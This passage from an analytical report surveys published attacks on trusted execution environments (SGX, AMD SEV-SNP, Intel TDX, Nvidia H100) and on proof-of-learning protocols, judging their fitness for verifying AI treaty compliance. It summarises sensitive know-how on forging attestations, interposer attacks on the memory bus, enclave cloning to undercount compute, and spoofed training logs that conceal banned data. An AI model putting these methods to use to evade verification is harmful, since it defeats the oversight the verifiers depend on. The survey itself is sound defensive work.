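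Recovery also depends on the secrets fused into the chip, from which the processor derives its other keys. In August 2024 the researcher Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted two of these root keys from one family of processors. *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw*, a post by the confidential-computing company Mithril Security, argues that this did no practical damage because the processors were no longer supported. That is probably fair for commercial users, but a verifier would have to make sure that no such processor was still on its list of trusted machines.

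### Why a published fix does not end the exposure

After Intel writes a microcode patch, each computer or motherboard maker has to include it in an update to the BIOS, the software that starts the machine, and the owner has to install that update. Intel's attestation service also has to start rejecting machines without the update, a step called TCB recovery (for "trusted computing base", the parts that everything else relies on). The application then has to act on the rejection.

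*SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a study of how well this process protected real products, sorts the known attacks by what they leak, which processors they affect, what fixes them, and whether Intel or the developer has to act. It also measures how long popular hardware vendors took to release updates for six common SGX vulnerabilities. Updates took almost two months from public disclosure, though some products had them before disclosure and others waited several months or never got them. These times don't include any delay by the owner in installing the update.

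The researchers then attacked two products in use. One was Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps transactions private by storing the same master key in an enclave on every participating computer. Intel was told about the ÆPIC Leak flaw on 5 December 2021, and the flaw was published with working code on 9 August 2022. Intel's attestation service still accepted unpatched machines, to give vendors time to update. The SGX.Fail team bought a vulnerable computer, joined the network by following its normal instructions, and extracted the master key, which could have decrypted every private transaction since the network began.

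The network stopped admitting new computers on 4 October 2022, 56 days after publication. Intel moved its TCB recovery forward from 7 March 2023 to 29 November 2022, which was still 112 days after publication and almost a year after the first private report. Popular servers and desktops would still not get their updates until January.

None of this could undo a theft, because anyone who had joined with a vulnerable machine before the freeze already had an encrypted copy of the master key and could extract it later, offline. Secret Network's developers estimated that 4 per cent of the computers registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable, but this estimate leaves out attackers who hid their preparations. Under a treaty, the equivalent would be a prover who copies the verifier's confidential test during the two months before the patch arrives. The verifier would have to write a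 new test, but might never learn that the old one had been copied.

The other product was PowerDVD, a Blu-ray playback program that used SGX to protect the decryption keys. Its maker, CyberLink, accepted machines that Intel's service reported as out of date, because few customers would install a BIOS update to watch a film. The researchers used Foreshadow to extract the attestation keys from an unpatched first-generation SGX processor, then forged attestations to get the decryption keys from CyberLink's server. Intel had published the fix for Foreshadow about four years earlier.

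A treaty verifier could be stricter than CyberLink and reject every unpatched machine on the day a flaw becomes public. But much of the prover's permitted work might then have to stop until its suppliers delivered an update. The prover would ask for a grace period, perhaps with good reason, and a prover who wanted to cheat could do so during that period.

### When the application is at fault

An application can also fail on a processor that works as Intel designed it. SGX does not limit how many copies of an enclave the operating system can start on one machine, and it gives all the copies the same identity and storage keys. Intel acknowledges that it offers no way to tell them apart. This limit becomes a security flaw only when an application relies on its enclave being the only copy.

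Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, examined 72 SGX-based applications and found that 14, about 20 per cent, were vulnerable to cloning. Databases did worst, with nine of the 14 databases examined vulnerable. A dishonest operator can run two copies of such a database and show different customers different contents. Eleven of the 14 vulnerable applications had no protection against cloning. The other three used counters that can only go up, which stop an operator from restoring old data but not from running a second copy.

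The researchers worked mainly from the applications' published designs and left out projects without proper documentation, so the 20 per cent figure may not hold for SGX software in general. None of the seven machine-learning applications in the sample was vulnerable, because an attacker gains nothing by running extra copies of them. A program that kept records for a treaty could easily be vulnerable. If an enclave counted how much computation a developer had used for training, the developer could start two copies, divide the work equally between them, and show the inspector only one. That copy's attestation would be genuine and its count accurate, but the count would omit half the training. On the coding sheet, this would be recorded as a failure of the counting program and would not change SGX's own survival time.

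Designers can prevent cloning by making every copy of an enclave register with an outside party that all sides trust. Briongos and colleagues consider such parties hard to find in most real applications, although in a treaty the verifier could presumably fill that role. They built a detector, CloneBuster, that needs no outside party. Each enclave repeatedly fills a chosen part of the processor's cache and checks whether another copy has displaced its data. In their tests, CloneBuster scored up to 0.99 on a scale where 1 means no missed copies and no false alarms. It relies on the same shared cache that the attackers of 2017 used, so a future processor that closed that side channel would probably disable the detector too.

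## The attack record of AMD SEV, Intel TDX and Nvidia confidential computing

Later trusted execution environments have mostly not resisted forged attestations, the attacks that matter most to a treaty verifier, for longer than SGX did, even though their designers could learn from SGX's failures. It took 34 months for anyone to publicly forge an attestation for the original SGX, and 33 months for TDX, Intel's next design.

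AMD's current design, SEV-SNP, is a partial exception. For about five years, nobody publicly forged its attestations using software alone. But researchers with physical access extracted the secret needed to forge them within eight months of the first chip, and three software forgeries have become public since April 2026.

### What each design added

SGX protects one part of a program, while the later designs protect a whole virtual machine (VM), the kind of simulated computer that cloud customers rent. The hypervisor, the software that runs VMs on a server, can normally read everything inside them, and confidential computing is meant to prevent that.

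AMD released Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) in June 2017. It encrypts each VM's memory with a separate key, but the hypervisor could still read the processor's registers, which hold the values in current use, whenever the VM paused. SEV-ES encrypts the registers too. AMD introduced it over the first two generations of its EPYC server chips, and we date it from the second, in August 2019. The hypervisor could still rearrange encrypted memory pages or restore old ones, even though it couldn't read them. SEV-SNP, which came with the "Milan" chips in March 2021, adds a table recording who owns each page, which the hardware checks.

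SEV-SNP also changed how the small secure processor on AMD chips signs attestations. In older designs, the processor used one fixed key, so anyone who took over an old version of its firmware could steal the key and claim to be running the newest version. SEV-SNP derives a different key for each version from a root seed burned into the chip. Roughly, firmware version *v* receives the seed after 255 − *v* rounds of hashing. Hashing is infeasible to reverse, so, as with SGX, old firmware can't calculate newer keys, but anyone who has the root seed can calculate the keys for every version.

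Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) first shipped in January 2023 and also protects whole VMs. Nvidia made a confidential mode available on its H100 chip the same year. The H100 signs a statement about itself, but attestation of the rest of the machine depends on a protected VM on the server's main processor, using either TDX or SEV-SNP.

### Time to each grade of break

The figures below are our calculations, in months from first shipment. "By" means that we know only the latest possible date.

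| Design | First shipped | Grade two | Grade three | Grade four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEV | Jun 2017 | 11: hypervisor extracts VM memory | By 53: voltage fault yields signing key | By 29: stolen key can sign false reports |
| SEV-ES | Aug 2019 | By 21: hypervisor runs its own code in the VM | By 27: voltage fault yields signing key | By 27, if a stolen key is enough |
| SEV-SNP | Mar 2021 | 32: hypervisor undoes the VM's memory writes | 5: hypervisor infers keys from ciphertext | 45: altered memory module; 61: software alone |
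| TDX | Jan 2023 | By 37: hypervisor takes over the VM | 21: side channel | 33: memory-bus attack yields signing key |
| Nvidia H100 | 2023 | None known | 22–33: through a forged TDX attestation | 22–33: same attack |

We leave out grade one because researchers could usually test the finished chips. SEV is an exception, since Hetzelt and Buhren published attacks on its design before the first chips shipped.

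The grade-four date for SEV-SNP is debatable. In 2021 Buhren and colleagues briefly disturbed the chip's voltage so that the secure processor would load their own firmware. That let them extract the root seed, which is enough to forge attestations. We use December 2024 instead because *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, 2025) presented a complete attack on attestation using about $10 of equipment. A verifier worried about attacks by a state should probably use the earlier date, which is eight months after the first chip was released.

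These five cases are also not independent. TDX attestations depend on an Intel enclave that SGX also uses, so one stolen key can defeat both. Nvidia's mode inherits the weaknesses of whichever processor it is paired with.

### Software attacks on SEV-SNP

CacheWarp, in November 2023, was the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. This year has brought at least six more.

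CISPA's *StackWarp* announcement (January 2026) described a flaw in five generations of AMD processor cores. A hostile hypervisor can redirect a program, without reading its memory, by interfering with the part of the processor that tracks the program's place in its work. AMD rated the flaw low in severity and told SecurityWeek that patches for server chips had been available since July 2025. The researchers considered it much more serious because an attacker could steal keys and passwords or take lasting control of the VM. The researchers' view is more relevant to a verifier, because a statement about which code was loaded is of little use if the operator can later change what that code does.

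In April, *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that misdirecting traffic on the chip's internal network could make the secure processor record SEV-SNP's protections as set up when they were not. An attacker could then read and change a VM's memory and forge its attestation reports. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack worked every time and did not need physical access.

Shinde's group at ETH Zurich had more success with the same internal network, tricking the secure processor into writing values chosen by the attacker (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026, *BREAKFAST*). Two more attacks, Mior and Skyfall, appeared in November, and each lets a hostile hypervisor read protected data. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* coverage, Mior can also fake the signed report if the attacker controls the server's BIOS. AMD had firmware for Mior dated 12 August but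 planned to send server makers the accompanying platform update only in December, so some owners probably still lack the complete fix.

This run of attacks looks like the familiarity effect that Clark and colleagues found in ordinary software. After several years of study, researchers know the secure processor and the parts around it well enough to find one flaw after another. Treating the six attacks as independent discoveries would be a mistake, but a worse one would be to assume that a design becomes safer just because it has been on sale for five years.

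AMD, like Intel with SGX, can recover from most of these attacks by releasing new firmware. AMD had a patch for StackWarp six months before the attack was published, which is better than Intel did with SGAxe. This works only while the root seed stays secret.

### The 2021 flaw and the root seed

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from Milan chips without touching the hardware. The paper came out in May, but the attack started from a flaw that AMD had acknowledged, without giving technical details, in a November 2021 security bulletin.

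On Milan chips, AMD's signature covers the firmware in its encrypted form. If an attacker changes the decryption key, the processor runs different code and the signature check still passes. AMD's first server chips did not have this problem because their signature covered the decrypted firmware, so Milan was worse in this respect than the chips it replaced. Newer chips add a separate check on the decrypted version.

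AMD dealt with the flaw in 2021 by no longer using encrypted firmware on these chips and raising the version number. The faulty code is permanent, so an attacker can still reinstall old firmware and take it over. The chain of hashes should make that harmless, since the old firmware cannot calculate a newer version's key. Shen and Qin agree that this was an effective defence against the original flaw.

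A second flaw defeated it. The chip stops firmware from reading the fuses that store the seed but still lets it write to them. Shen and Qin found two ways to use that write access to learn the seed, which let them sign reports for any firmware version, including ones AMD has not released.

AMD replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket", because the attack depends on a flaw already disclosed. The researchers print the reply in full. AMD's argument is weak because the defence against the first flaw assumed that the seed would stay secret, and the second flaw means it doesn't. The attack also stays within AMD's threat model, which treats the BIOS and hypervisor as hostile, so we count it as both grade two and grade four.

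November 2021 and May 2026 are 54 months apart. A state laboratory could have started the same work from the same bulletin in 2021, so the chips may have been safe for several years less than the public date suggests.

The damage from stealing a seed is limited because each seed belongs to one chip, whereas Foreshadow exposed millions of machines. Both methods also permanently change the chip, and an inspector able to examine it might find the changes. A treaty verifier could refuse Milan chips, but a prover that had been allowed to use them could have extracted the seed from every one it owned.

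### The review of TDX

The best evidence about the security of TDX's software comes from a mid-2025 project in which Google and Intel attacked it together. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026) describes the five vulnerabilities they found. One let a hostile hypervisor take complete control of a protected VM. The other four leaked confidential memory from the TDX module, the Intel software that enforces the protection.

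Intel fixed all five vulnerabilities before the report came out in February 2026, and Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers. Earlier reviews by Google and Microsoft, each working with Intel, had also found vulnerabilities, so the grade-two date in the table is only an upper limit.

Version 1.5 of the module also added 34,862 lines of code, mostly to let cloud companies move a running VM between machines or run one VM inside another. A treaty verifier may need neither feature and could reasonably ask for a smaller module without them. If the module keeps growing, the years that version 1.0 survived are weak evidence about the security of the code in use today.

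It would be unfair to hold the review against Intel, because a company that invites experts in, gives them source code and publishes the results will have more recorded flaws than one that keeps everyone out. The review left out side channels and the enclave that signs attestations, and the team could not get the source code for a component that checks the machine's configuration. The team used Google's Gemini models to help analyse the code. Attackers can use similar models, so future designs may face more scrutiny in their first year than TDX did.

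### Attacks on the memory bus

In October 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) showed that the memory encryption in all of these server designs has a weakness. Anyone who can watch the memory bus, which connects the processor to the memory modules, can exploit it.

The encryption is deterministic. If *m* is the data, *a* its address in memory and *k* the machine's secret key, the ciphertext is

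c = E(k, a, m).

While the key stays the same, writing the same data to the same address produces the same ciphertext. An observer can recognise repeated ciphertext without being able to decrypt it.

Recognising repeated ciphertexts can be enough to recover a signing key. Suppose a program prepares a table of 16 values before it signs something, then looks up entries in an order that depends on the secret key. The observer watches the program fill the table and notes the ciphertext of each entry. When the program later fetches an entry, the observer recognises its ciphertext and learns which entry was used. The order of the lookups reveals the key. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key by watching a single signature.

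The original SGX did not have this weakness, because its encryption used a value that changed with every write, so the same data produced different ciphertext each time. Intel dropped this value when it moved SGX to servers, where it wanted to protect up to 1 terabyte of memory rather than 512 megabytes. Inferring contents from repeated ciphertext is therefore easier on the newer server chips than on the desktop chips of 2015.

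Chuang and colleagues placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot, and recorded the traffic with an old logic analyser. The whole setup cost under $1,000, compared with around $170,000 in earlier work, and they could build the interposer with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They also needed control of the operating system, which a prover already has, because their equipment could watch only one memory channel and the data they wanted had to pass through it.

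With the stolen key, the team could sign any SGX or TDX statement. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that Intel's verification gave its highest trust level to a forged TDX statement that contained nonsense where the description of the software should be. On AMD's newest chips, the team extracted signing keys from a program running inside a protected VM, which is serious but not the same as stealing AMD's attestation key.

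The researchers passed Nvidia's attestation without extracting a key from an Nvidia chip. They presented a genuine statement from a GPU in a different computer. Normally the protected VM confirms that the GPU belongs to the same machine, but the researchers had already forged the VM's own statement.

Suppose a developer must show that its GPUs run only an approved program. It could keep some GPUs in the approved state to supply genuine signed statements, while other GPUs did undeclared training without any protection. The signatures would all be valid, so to catch this the verifier would need another way to tie each statement to a particular GPU in a particular machine.

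TEE.fail is one of a series of cheap attacks on server memory:

| Attack | Public | Designs attacked | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Dec 2024 | SEV-SNP | About $10 | Attestation defeated |
| WireTap | Sep 2025 | SGX | Under $1,000 | Attestation key stolen |
| Battering RAM | Sep 2025 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Protected memory exposed |
| TEE.fail | Oct 2025 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestations forged; Nvidia's check passed |
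| DDRop | Sep 2026 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $200 | Processor accepts outdated data |

WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on servers with the older DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended this kind of attack to DDR5. WireTap and TEE.fail are passive attacks, while Battering RAM's interposer actively misleads the processor about where data is stored. The WireTap team told The Hacker News (2025) that WireTap and Battering RAM exploit complementary properties of the same deterministic encryption, with WireTap mainly exposing secrets and Battering RAM mainly defeating integrity.

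Battering RAM, made public nine months after BadRAM, also bypassed AMD's fix for that earlier attack. In BadRAM, an altered memory module reports twice its real size, so that two addresses point to the same location. AMD responded by checking for such duplicates when the machine starts. Battering RAM creates them after that check has finished.

Firmware updates won't fix deterministic encryption. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not update the encryption engine in existing processors, and *TEE Anchor (2026)* concludes that waiting for robust new hardware is not realistic this year. An effective repair would therefore require a new generation of chips, which would take a long time to replace those already in use.

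### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD do not regard the bus attacks as failures of their products. Intel repeated in its *TEE.fail* (2025) notice that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigations.

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that one company typically owns a cloud's building and runs its hypervisor. Under SEV-SNP's threat model, that company is untrusted when it runs the software but trusted not to attack the hardware. They argue that the bus attacks confirm that AMD was right to exclude physical attacks, since the design was never meant to stop them.

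Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to address. For ordinary cloud customers, we think the manufacturers have the better case. A large data centre has armed guards and biometric locks, and the company would lose a lot of business if customers caught its staff tampering with their servers. Anyone trying to install an interposer there would have to get past many people who might report it.

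Under a treaty, those guards would work for the prover, so they would keep the verifier away from the machines while the prover's engineers did whatever they wanted to them.

Some operators of blockchain systems now check that a processor is in a trusted data centre, or accept only processors on an approved list. Both methods could work in a treaty if the verifier controls them, but a list signed only by the prover would be useless. Inspectors could record each processor's identity, check the machine for extra hardware and seal it. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped to develop Battering RAM, warns that someone with access to the motherboard could carry out the attack without leaving a trace, but a good seal should still show that someone had opened the case.

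If inspectors can keep the prover out of the hardware, the relevant time to a forged SEV-SNP attestation is 61 months, the figure for software attacks alone. Otherwise it is 45 months, or eight months if we count from the theft of the root seed. The quality of the seals may therefore matter more than the choice of processor.

Seals do not protect against the manufacturer. The Ritual engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep copies of the root keys for every processor they sell, and that the US government could force them to hand the keys over. The essay calls this speculative. Even so, a Chinese verifier checking American data centres would rely on attestations from companies under American law, and would want this concern resolved before accepting them.

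### Hardware with no known grade-four break

A fair count should also include designs that have survived. The clearest candidate is Nitro Enclaves, which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, released in October 2020. As of December 2026, we know of no public forgery of a Nitro attestation, so we record its time to first break as at least 74 months (a censored entry).

This is weak evidence of security, because AWS runs the Nitro hardware in its own buildings. Outside researchers can't buy a machine and attach equipment to it, as they did with Intel and AMD servers. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, Nitro is not a hardware TEE in the same sense as the others and does not encrypt memory. It offers no protection against an AWS insider with physical access, and AWS signs the attestations, so a verifier could rely on Nitro only by trusting AWS.

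We also know of no public extraction of the H100's own signing key. Its survival time is censored at 36 to 47 months, depending on which date in 2023 we count from. The chip's main memory sits in the same package as the processor, with no slot for an interposer, which probably makes a bus attack much harder. But researchers have had less reason to try extracting the key, because TEE.fail got past Nvidia's check without it. We therefore give this survival time less weight than an equally long one for SGX, which dozens of teams attacked directly.

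Some smartcard chips and hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant boxes in which banks keep their keys, have also been broken. In 2019 two researchers at Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, used a software attack to take all the secrets from one hardware security module. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab copied signing keys from Infineon security chips with about €11,000 of equipment. Each model would need its own row in a table, with a note of how much independent testing it had received.

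The Infineon flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations, much longer than any attestation in the table above lasted. Lack of scrutiny doesn't fully explain this, because certification laboratories had physically examined the chips. The chips are also much easier to secure, since they can keep a small secret in their own memory and run only a little code. They couldn't protect an AI training run, but they might be suitable for signing the readings of a sealed sensor or giving each machine an identity that is hard to copy.

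## Spoofing of proof-of-learning and later training-verification protocols

Proof-of-learning (PoL) lasted much less time than most of the TEEs. Its designers published it in March 2021, and a second group published the first spoofs that August. The designers disputed those spoofs, then a year later published their own, which needed less computation.

Newer protocols can catch these spoofs. But the evidence for their security is still mainly experimental, and they can miss cheating that matters a lot under a treaty, such as adding a small amount of banned data to an otherwise honest training run.

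### How the 2021 protocol works

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, had two uses in mind. A developer whose model had been stolen could prove who trained it, and a developer who had outsourced training could check that the contractor did the work. The protocol runs as follows:

1. The prover starts from random weights. Each training step calculates a gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the model's errors on one batch of data. A setting called the learning rate determines how far the weights move.
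2. Every *k* steps, the prover saves a checkpoint. The log also records the data in each batch, a signature of that data, and settings such as the learning rate.
3. The prover encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, so that nobody can copy it and claim to have been first.
4. The verifier runs a statistical test on the starting weights to check that they look random. If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.
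5. For each epoch (one full pass through the data), the verifier measures the distance between neighbouring checkpoints and picks the *Q* largest jumps.
6. For each of these, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the *k* steps with the logged data. If W is the next checkpoint in the log and W′ is the verifier's own result, the stretch passes when d(W′, W) ≤ δ, where d is a measure of distance and δ is a fixed threshold.

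Jia and colleagues tested this on two small image-recognition networks, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, using the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets, which each have 50,000 training images. Training took 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in all. With a checkpoint at every step and *Q* set to 1, the verifier would repeat only 200 of those steps.

### Why the threshold cannot be zero

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding. AI chips add many values in an order that can differ from run to run, so two honest runs from the same starting point diverge.

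Jia and colleagues compared this drift with the distance between two independently trained models. The drift was about 0.1 per cent of that distance after one step and about 96 per cent after all 78,000 steps on CIFAR-10, so repeating the whole run gave a model almost as different from the original as an unrelated one. The verifier therefore compares short stretches of training.

The right threshold also depends on the hardware. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) repeated individual training steps of a small digit-recognition network. The largest errors were around 10^-8 when both runs used the same GPU, and around 10^-7 when the repeat used a different GPU model.

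A verifier that had tested only its own GPU might set δ just above 10^-8, and would then reject an honest prover who had used the other GPU model. Raising δ to just above 10^-7 would let that prover pass, but would also let cheating provers deviate about ten times as far.

### What the designers claimed

Jia and colleagues claimed that a spoof would take at least as much work as honest training. To support this, they considered a thief who has the finished model but not the log. The thief could try to build a false log either backwards from the final weights or forwards from a random start.

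A thief working backwards has to undo each training step, and checking even one candidate answer takes as much computation as the step itself. When the researchers tried to save work with larger backward steps, the errors grew quickly. The weights they reached also failed the test of whether training had started from random values.

The thief could work forwards by briefly training a fresh model and then jumping to the stolen one. That jump was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models, so a verifier who checked only the largest jump in each epoch would find it.

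These were good reasons to think spoofing was hard, but not a proof. Jia and colleagues stated the claim about working backwards as a conjecture because they knew of no way to prove it formally. They also admitted that someone who knew *Q* could fool the verifier by making *Q* large but genuine updates in every epoch. They suggested checking more updates, adding random checks, or testing the checkpoints' accuracy.

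### The first spoofs

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, August 2021) described three attacks, all of which change the training images slightly so that the verifier's re-run produces the result the attacker wants.

Attack I, which the researchers called a "strawman", tries to reach the stolen model in one jump. It failed in their own tests, with an error of 0.28 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.03 for an honest log that took about the same time to produce.

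Attacks II and III worked much better. They place each false checkpoint within δ of the next, then alter the images so that training on them hardly changes the weights. The verifier's re-run therefore ends close to both its starting point and the next checkpoint, and the segment passes. Attack III saves time by altering several batches at once.

A spoof needs enough steps to keep the checkpoints close together, but too many make it slower than honest training. The table shows the approximate range of steps in which each attack both passed verification and saved time, with a checkpoint every 100 steps.

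| Data and model | Steps in honest training | Steps in attack II | Steps in attack III |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 78,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
| Ten classes of ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 20,200 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

Zhang and colleagues could not see any difference between the altered images and the originals. Their attacks also succeeded when the attacker used a slower GPU than the honest prover, and when the attacker's images did not overlap with the prover's.

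### The designers' reply, and their own spoofs

Four researchers, including some of PoL's designers, replied in a May 2022 blog post (Fang, Jia and colleagues, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*). They pointed out that even the honest logs in Zhang's tests had errors about ten times smaller than in the original work, which suggested that Zhang's team had produced and checked its logs on the same machine. They also argued that the verifier, not the attacker, should choose the interval *k*. When they shortened it from 100 steps to 10, the attack failed on CIFAR-100.

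According to the post, PoL's weaknesses could be "easily addressed" if provers published only hashes of their training data, so that an attacker could not get the data itself.

Three months later, a larger team that again included PoL's designers was much more pessimistic, agreeing with Zhang's group that the protocol was insecure (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*). They still could not get attack I to work, and they confirmed that a shorter interval stopped attack II. But they presented two new spoofs that needed neither a convenient choice of *k* nor the training data.

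The first, the infinitesimal update attack, needs no training. Suppose a log has 780 checkpoints and the distance from the starting weights to the stolen model is scaled to 1. Evenly spaced false checkpoints are then about 0.0013 apart. The attacker declares a learning rate so close to zero that the verifier's re-run barely changes the weights and ends about 0.0013 from the next checkpoint, well within the threshold of 0.008 that Fang and colleagues used. In their tests, the spoof passed even when the verifier checked every update.

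The spoof also takes roughly a three-hundredth of the computation of honest training when *k* is 100. Fang and colleagues measured computation in forward passes, where one pass means running the model once on a batch, and a normal training step takes about three. Per checkpoint, the spoof needs at most one pass, while honest training needs about 300.

Fang and colleagues estimated that attack II needs much more computation than Zhang's group had reported. By our calculation from Fang's figures, a 1,000-step version would need almost twice as much computation as honest training, which conflicts with the times Zhang's group measured. Attack III would still need only about 2 per cent of the computation of honest training.

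The second new spoof exploits a weakness that Jia and colleagues admitted in 2021. The attacker puts five large, genuine updates into each epoch and fabricates the rest. A verifier who checks only the five largest updates in each epoch sees only the genuine ones and finds nothing wrong.

Both spoofs would be serious under a treaty. In the infinitesimal update attack, the logged data can be anything, even random values, so a developer who had trained on banned biological sequences could submit a log that lists only harmless text and ends at the same model.

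Shavit's version of the protocol should be harder to fool in this way, because invented checkpoints would not match the hashes recorded on the chips. That protection depends on the chips' firmware and signing keys, so it could fail in the same way as the TEEs.

### Five months or seventeen

We date the break to August 2021, so PoL survived five months. Zhang's attacks stayed within the published threat model, which lets the attacker see and alter the training data. The interval of 100 steps was not unusually lax. Jia and colleagues had reported that saving a checkpoint about once per epoch, or every 390 steps, kept errors well below the distance between unrelated models and needed no extra storage.

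The case was in dispute for a year, but the designers accepted Zhang's conclusion in 2022, so this report dates the break to the original attack.

August 2022, seventeen months after publication, is also a reasonable date, because a verifier could have stopped attack II by choosing a smaller *k*, and only the later spoofs showed that changing the settings was not enough. This date assumes that the first version of the paper describing those spoofs, which had a different title, already contained them. On either date, PoL failed at both grade two and grade four.

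### Why Fang's team could not prove a repaired version secure

A fixed threshold doesn't account for how far the weights moved. An error of 0.001 is small if the weights moved by 0.1, but it is as large as the whole update if they moved by 0.001. Fang and colleagues therefore tried a threshold that shrinks with the size of the update, and it detected every spoof known at the time.

They could not prove that it would stop new ones. They concluded that a proof would have to wait for progress on three open problems in the theory of how neural networks learn:

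- **Noise.** They proved that for any chosen rate of accepting honest steps, there is a smallest threshold that achieves it. But they could not calculate that threshold, because the noise depends on the hardware, the software and the state of the model.
- **Sampling.** Checking part of a log is safe only if a false step anywhere in it would make at least one of the checked steps fail. Nobody knew how to choose such a sample.
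- **Shortcuts.** Someone who already has the finished weights might be able to find a genuine training path to them for less than the cost of the original training. Nobody had shown that this was impossible.

The third problem is hard because training a neural network can produce many different sets of final weights. When Fang and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random choices, the final weights from different runs were further from each other than from zero.

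Fang and colleagues also tried to steer a new model towards a stolen one by reordering the training data. In the cases they plotted, no training image produced an update that moved the new model closer to the stolen one. Synthetic data did not work either. This is encouraging, but a better method could still exist, and they expected that one would most likely come from advances in learning theory.

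### Proof-of-Training-Data

The third problem matters less under a treaty, because the prover usually trained the model itself rather than stealing it, has the real log, and wants to hide part of what it did. It may even be willing to use more computation to produce the false log than it used for training, so a guarantee that spoofing takes a lot of computation would not be enough.

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tried to solve this harder problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Their protocol, Proof-of-Training-Data, is meant to make a prover reveal which data it trained on, however much computation it uses to cheat.

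Their first defence stops the prover from choosing the random starting weights or the order of the data. The protocol sets both from a hash of the whole dataset, and changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different order. The prover can't tailor its data to particular weights, because it must choose the data before it knows the weights.

The second defence relies on a quirk of training, which is that models remember recent data especially well for a while. For a piece of data x and a checkpoint W, the verifier calculates

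M(x, W) = (average error on data kept out of training) − (error on x).

If the average error on unseen data is 3.2 and the error on a piece of training data is 3.0, then M is 0.2. In honest runs, M was usually highest at the checkpoint saved just after the model had trained on that data. Invented checkpoints did not show this pattern.

The memory test takes little enough compute to use on every stretch of the log, so the verifier needs to re-run training only for the stretches that look suspicious. Choi and colleagues report that their new tests take 1.3 per cent of the compute used in the original training, not counting any re-runs. They tested the protocol mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and also found the memory pattern in models with up to a billion parameters.

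The tests caught logs that joined two runs or filled a gap with invented checkpoints. They could also flag runs in which the prover had secretly skipped some of the declared data. Choi and colleagues say that their defences defeat every attack published against PoL, but Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later wrote in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* that the weakness in protocols based on re-running training "has not been fixed yet".

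Undeclared data is much harder to detect. The verifier can't test whether a model remembers data that the verifier has never seen, and the memory test missed a run with 50 per cent more data in one stretch of training. That addition made the weights move unusually far, which a verifier could notice. So did adding just 5 per cent of a different kind of data, computer code. But the designers say a modest addition in a few stretches would escape detection.

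This gap is serious for a ban on particular biological sequences, because a prover might need only a small amount of banned data. Choi and colleagues also warn that a prover could disguise a large change by secretly using a lower learning rate than it declared. The protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the prover cannot commit in advance to data that does not yet exist.

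We do not count these gaps as breaks, since the designers never claimed to have closed them. A treaty verifier would still need another way to cover them.

### Checking a log without the training data

Some provers will refuse to hand over their data. A verifier can instead look for statistical patterns in the checkpoints, such as how far the weights move between them. One scheme of this type assumed that an attacker had much less data than the honest prover and did not know the prover's starting weights. Chang and colleagues defeated it by dropping both assumptions and saving checkpoints every five epochs instead of every epoch.

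Five of the scheme's six measurements then gave the same result for a real log and a forged one. The sixth, the maximum jump between checkpoints, should have been smaller for the real log, but it was 0.021, compared with 0.019 for the forgery. We count the attack as grade three because it went outside the scheme's threat model. The attack's assumptions are closer to treaty conditions than the scheme's, since a prover under a treaty has all its own data and knows exactly where its training began.

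Chang and colleagues then proposed a replacement. The verifier creates artificial images that would move the model along roughly the path in the log, trains new models on those images, and tests their accuracy on real images. If the log is genuine, the artificial images should contain useful information about the real training data, so the new models should be more accurate.

The team tried four kinds of forgery on three image-recognition networks. When the verifier created enough artificial images, the real log always scored higher in accuracy than the best forgery, by 7 to 41 per cent. The margin was largest for the most complex network and dataset. With too few images, a forged log sometimes scored higher than the real one, in one case with almost twice the accuracy.

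The researchers also offer a mathematical argument that forged logs contain less information about their data. They assume that finding data to produce a chosen update always takes more computation than running the training step. Jia and colleagues had only conjectured something close to this. If someone finds a method that takes less computation, the argument no longer holds.

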